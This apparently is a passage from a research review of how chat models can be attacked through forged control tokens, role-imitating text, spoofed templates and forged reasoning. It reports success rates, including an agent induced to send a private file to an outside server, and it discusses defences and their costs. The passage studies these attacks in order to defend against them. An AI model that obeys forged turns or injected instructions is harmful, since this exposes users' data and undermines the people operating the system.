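Nobody seems to have settled the question for refusals by giving the same harmful requests to a chat model and its base model as bare text, in a foreign template and in the chat model's own template. The comparison would also need matching harmless requests and a separate count of coherent replies. If the chat model reverts to base-model behaviour on bare requests, the two models' coherent replies to those requests should be harmful about equally often. If refusing generalises less well than answering, the chat model should give more coherent replies than its base, and it should refuse more often as the prompt looks more like a chat. Using two chat models trained from the same base, such as Vicuna and Llama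 2 Chat, would make the test stronger.

### Control tokens in user input

A chat template works because the model has learned to treat certain token IDs as boundaries, which also gives attackers a reason to forge them. In a base model with untrained chat tokens, a forged boundary would have as little meaning as a real one. Developers of open models publish the written form of their control tokens, so anyone can type one into a message, and the tokenizer may convert it to the real token ID.

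Yang, Jang and Lim (2026), in *Nameless Tokenization*, checked the tokenizers of 256 widely downloaded chat models. With default settings, all 256 could turn text in a user's message into a real control token. The usual remedy is a setting that encodes such text as ordinary characters, but 56.6% of the tokenizers could still do this with the setting on, because it covers only tokens that the developer registered as "special". Developers often leave out the markers for tool calls, tool results and reasoning. The setting worked on every tokenizer from Meta, Google and OpenAI in the sample but failed on 84.7% of Qwen's.

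Filters instead delete or replace known markers before tokenization, which damages legitimate text. If a programmer asks why a chat template is broken, for instance, the model will answer about a template with its markers missing. Yang and colleagues (a different team from the one that described Qwen2) tested this with 200 tasks such as copying or counting the markers in a message. Five chat models got 8.5% right without a filter and 2.2% with a filter that deletes the markers. The unfiltered score was low because copying a real control token can end the reply.

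Their own solution is to encode the template and the messages separately. If $E$ is the encoder for messages and $C$ is the set of control tokens in the template, the goal is

$$E(t) \cap C = \emptyset \quad \text{for every text } t.$$

One defense removes the control tokens from the message encoder's lookup table, so no text can produce them. The software instead inserts the template's tokens directly by ID. With this defense, scores on the marker tasks rose to 59.9%, and accuracy on ordinary tasks hardly changed, going from 89.1% to 88.9%.

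Yang and colleagues then measured how much this protects against an instruction hidden in text that the model should only process, such as a review to classify. An attack counted as successful if the model's output contained a string specified in the hidden instruction. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over the models.

| How the hidden instruction arrives | No defence | Markers deleted | Separate encoding |
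|---|---|---|---|
| With no marker | 62.5 | 62.2 | 62.4 |
| After misspelled markers | 93.0 | 93.0 | 93.0 |
| In a forged user turn | 99.9 | 74.6 | 92.8 |
| In a forged system message | 46.9 | 64.5 | 68.0 |
| In a forged tool result | 33.1 | 34.0 | 7.4 |

Misspelled markers succeed equally often under all three conditions because they contain no control token for the encoder to block and aren't on the filter's list. A forged user turn succeeds about 37 points more often than an instruction with no marker, and roughly 30 of those points remain when its markers are encoded as ordinary text. Most of the effect therefore comes from text that looks like a boundary. Encoding the markers as ordinary text even makes forged system messages more successful, probably because the same text then stays inside the user's turn.

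The real control tokens matter more when the model already has another defense. Yang and colleagues added a sentence to the system message telling the model to treat the user's message as data. On Llama 3.1 8B, this cut the success rate of an unmarked instruction to 4.1%, but a forged turn still succeeded 98.3% of the time. Separate encoding lowered the forged turn's success rate to 50.0%. Results for the tool channel also improved a great deal, mostly because of Qwen3.8-27B.

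### Ordinary text that imitates a role

A tokenizer cannot block an imitation that uses only ordinary words. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) argue that such imitations work because chat models identify the speaker mainly from how a text sounds, even when the role tag names a different speaker.

To measure this, they trained *role probes*, simple classifiers that read a model's internal state. For each model, they took 250 passages of web text and put every passage into the markup of five roles: system, user, assistant, tool, and the model's own reasoning before it answers. From the hidden state $h$ at each token of the passage, the probe estimates the role $r$ as

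$$p(r \mid h) = \frac{e^{w_r \cdot h + a_r}}{\sum_{r'} e^{w_{r'} \cdot h + a_{r'}}},$$

where training sets the weights $w_r$ and the constants $a_r$. The words are the same for all five roles, so the probe can succeed only by detecting what the markup does to the hidden state. Ye and colleagues left out the tags' own hidden states and used filler text to keep position from giving the answer away.

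The probe was then applied to a conversation about tomato growing between a user and gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model. With the correct tags, it gave the passages of reasoning an average probability of 85% for the reasoning role. With no tags, the average was 83%. With the whole conversation in user tags, it was 85%, and the average for the user role was only 2%.

Those three figures come from a single conversation, but a larger check on four models gave similar results. Ye and colleagues put 200 conversations with real users' messages into tool tags. The probes still assigned the users' messages a 76% to 88% probability for the user role, and never more than 20% for the tool role.

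The readings also predict which attacks succeed. In one experiment, a model acting as an agent had to summarise a web page that contained an instruction to send a private file to an outside server. Ye and colleagues kept the instruction fixed but introduced it with 212 different texts, for instance ones stating which role it came from. They grouped 1,000 attempts by how strongly the probe classified the instruction as coming from the user. Attack success rose from 2% in the lowest group to 70% in the highest. The probe's reading was available before the model generated anything.

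That experiment shows a strong association, but the introductions could have influenced the model in other ways. Another experiment, which comes closer to isolating the effect of style, used text that imitates a model's own reasoning and argues for answering a harmful request. The attack succeeded 61% of the time, but only 10% of the time when another model had rewritten the same argument in ordinary prose. Absurd arguments worked about as well as plausible ones, which suggests that the models were not evaluating the argument.

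Ye and colleagues conclude that the boundary between roles "does not exist in latent space", that is, in the model's internal representations. This is stronger than their evidence. A probe looks along particular directions in the hidden state, and the model could keep the information from the tags elsewhere and still use it. Other experiments show that tags do affect behaviour:

- In *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026), changing only the role tag around an identical text changed whether models pointed out an error in it.
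- In *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026), a model saw eight general question-and-answer exchanges before each test question. When they appeared as real chat turns, it changed 19 of 41 answers in response to a cue. When the same exchanges appeared inside one user message, it changed none.
- In Yang and colleagues' test, a forged tool result worked far less often once its markers were no longer real control tokens.

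The safest reading is that a chat model uses both tags and style, and that style often wins when they conflict.

### Is this inherited from pre-training?

A chat model plausibly gets this habit from its base model. Most pre-training text has no role tags, so a base model has to work out who is speaking from names, wording and layout. Assistant training then adds tags to a model that can already identify speakers without them. The appended space is a similar case, in which a pattern from web text seems to override later training. *Many Biases, One Circuit* also argues that later training adjusts a mechanism from pre-training, although it studies how models respond to cues rather than how they identify speakers.

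But assistant training could produce the habit by itself. In conversation data, the style of a text almost always matches its tags. Text in user tags sounds like a user, and text in reasoning tags sounds like reasoning. A model can reduce its loss by relying on either the tags or the style, and it doesn't learn from this data which to follow when they differ.

In gpt-oss-20b's template, reasoning begins directly after a marker, so its first word has no space in front and gets a different token from the same word in mid-sentence. Ye and colleagues found that the version without the space strongly raised the probe's reasoning score, while the version with the space did not. The model probably learned this association in later training, from reasoning in that template, because ordinary documents use the same token at the start of any kind of text.

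Ye and colleagues tested no base models, so the origin of the habit remains an inference. Their method is hard to repeat on a base model that was never trained on the role tags, because a probe trained on those tags would detect only the effects of their empty or arbitrary vectors. One alternative is to train the probe on the chat model and apply it to the base model's hidden states for untagged dialogue. If the probe separated users from assistants there, that would support the idea that the chat model inherited the habit from the base model, provided that the two models' internal representations are similar enough to compare. Testing checkpoints from before and after mid-training could show when the separation appears.

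### Defences and what they cost

Jiang and colleagues trained Vicuna on harmful requests in spoofed formats, each followed by a refusal. They used 60% of the requests for training and the rest for testing. After 20 passes through the data, the harmful-reply rate was 0.0% both without markup and in ChatML, and at most 6.4% when the attacker supplied the start of the reply. Protection against one wrong format doesn't automatically extend to another, however. After five passes, the rate was 2.6% without markup but still 33.3% in ChatML.

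The defence lowered the model's score on MT-Bench, a test of helpfulness in conversation, from 6.28 to 6.02. Jiang and colleagues call this drop significant, but the score depended heavily on the training settings. When they mixed in harmless examples, it ranged from 5.26 to 6.36, and the settings with the highest score left some attacks working. MT-Bench also doesn't show whether the model began to refuse harmless requests in odd formats, which would be an easy way to reach a 0% attack success rate. Two simpler defences stopped fewer attacks and lowered the MT-Bench score by a similar amount, to 6.07 for a reminder in the prompt and 5.93 for a change to how the model picks its words.

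Safety mid-training might make refusals less dependent on the template, because some of its training data consists of plain documents, but Zhao and colleagues' benchmarks don't test this.

Other defences try to give the model a reliable signal of where text comes from. One approach reserves delimiters for the software, filters them out of untrusted text, and trains the model to follow instructions only in the trusted part. The filter has the cost that Yang and colleagues measured, and the training has to teach the model to ignore convincing imitations. Another approach marks every token instead of only the boundaries. In the simplest version, the model receives

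$$x_i = E_{t_i} + s_{r_i},$$

where $E_{t_i}$ is the usual embedding of token $t_i$ and $s_{r_i}$ is a learned vector for its role. The software assigns the role, so an attacker can't change it by writing in a different style. This suits the problem that Ye and colleagues describe, but it requires changing and retraining the model. Yang and colleagues tested published models with embedding-based separation and found that it left their own defence nothing to add. It also cost 11.4 points of accuracy on harmless tasks.

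Developers can also train a model to rank its inputs, with system messages above user messages and user messages above tool results. This needs no new architecture, but it helps only if the model can identify the role each text belongs to. Ye and colleagues argue that current models often recognise familiar attacks instead, and cite human testers who reached success rates close to 100% against models with near-perfect benchmark scores. If developers respond by training models to discount anything that sounds like a command or like reasoning, the models may also discount their real users' instructions and their own reasoning. Role probes could help by showing whether a defence changes how a model identifies roles or only teaches it more attacks to refuse.

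None of these defences can fully protect an open model from the person running it, so they are more useful for hosted services and agents. If a service accepts only a list of messages and builds the prompt itself, its users also can't leave out the template.

### Newer models

The models tested in *ChatBug* are long out of date, and their scores are little evidence of how current ones would behave. Imitation still worked on more recent models. Ye and colleagues' forged reasoning succeeded 17% to 52% of the time against the GPT-5 family, which had resisted nearly all the ordinary attacks. It succeeded 74% to 92% of the time against GLM-4.6, Kimi-K2 and MiniMax-M2. Ye and colleagues expect developers to train new models to recognise this attack.

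Yang and colleagues' results from September 2026 vary widely between models. A single defensive sentence in the system message stopped nearly every attack on Gemma 4 31B but none on gpt-oss-20b. Qwen3.8-27B's tokenizer turned some altered markers into real control tokens even with the protective setting on. These are mid-sized open models, and none of the studies covers the strongest closed models of late 2026.
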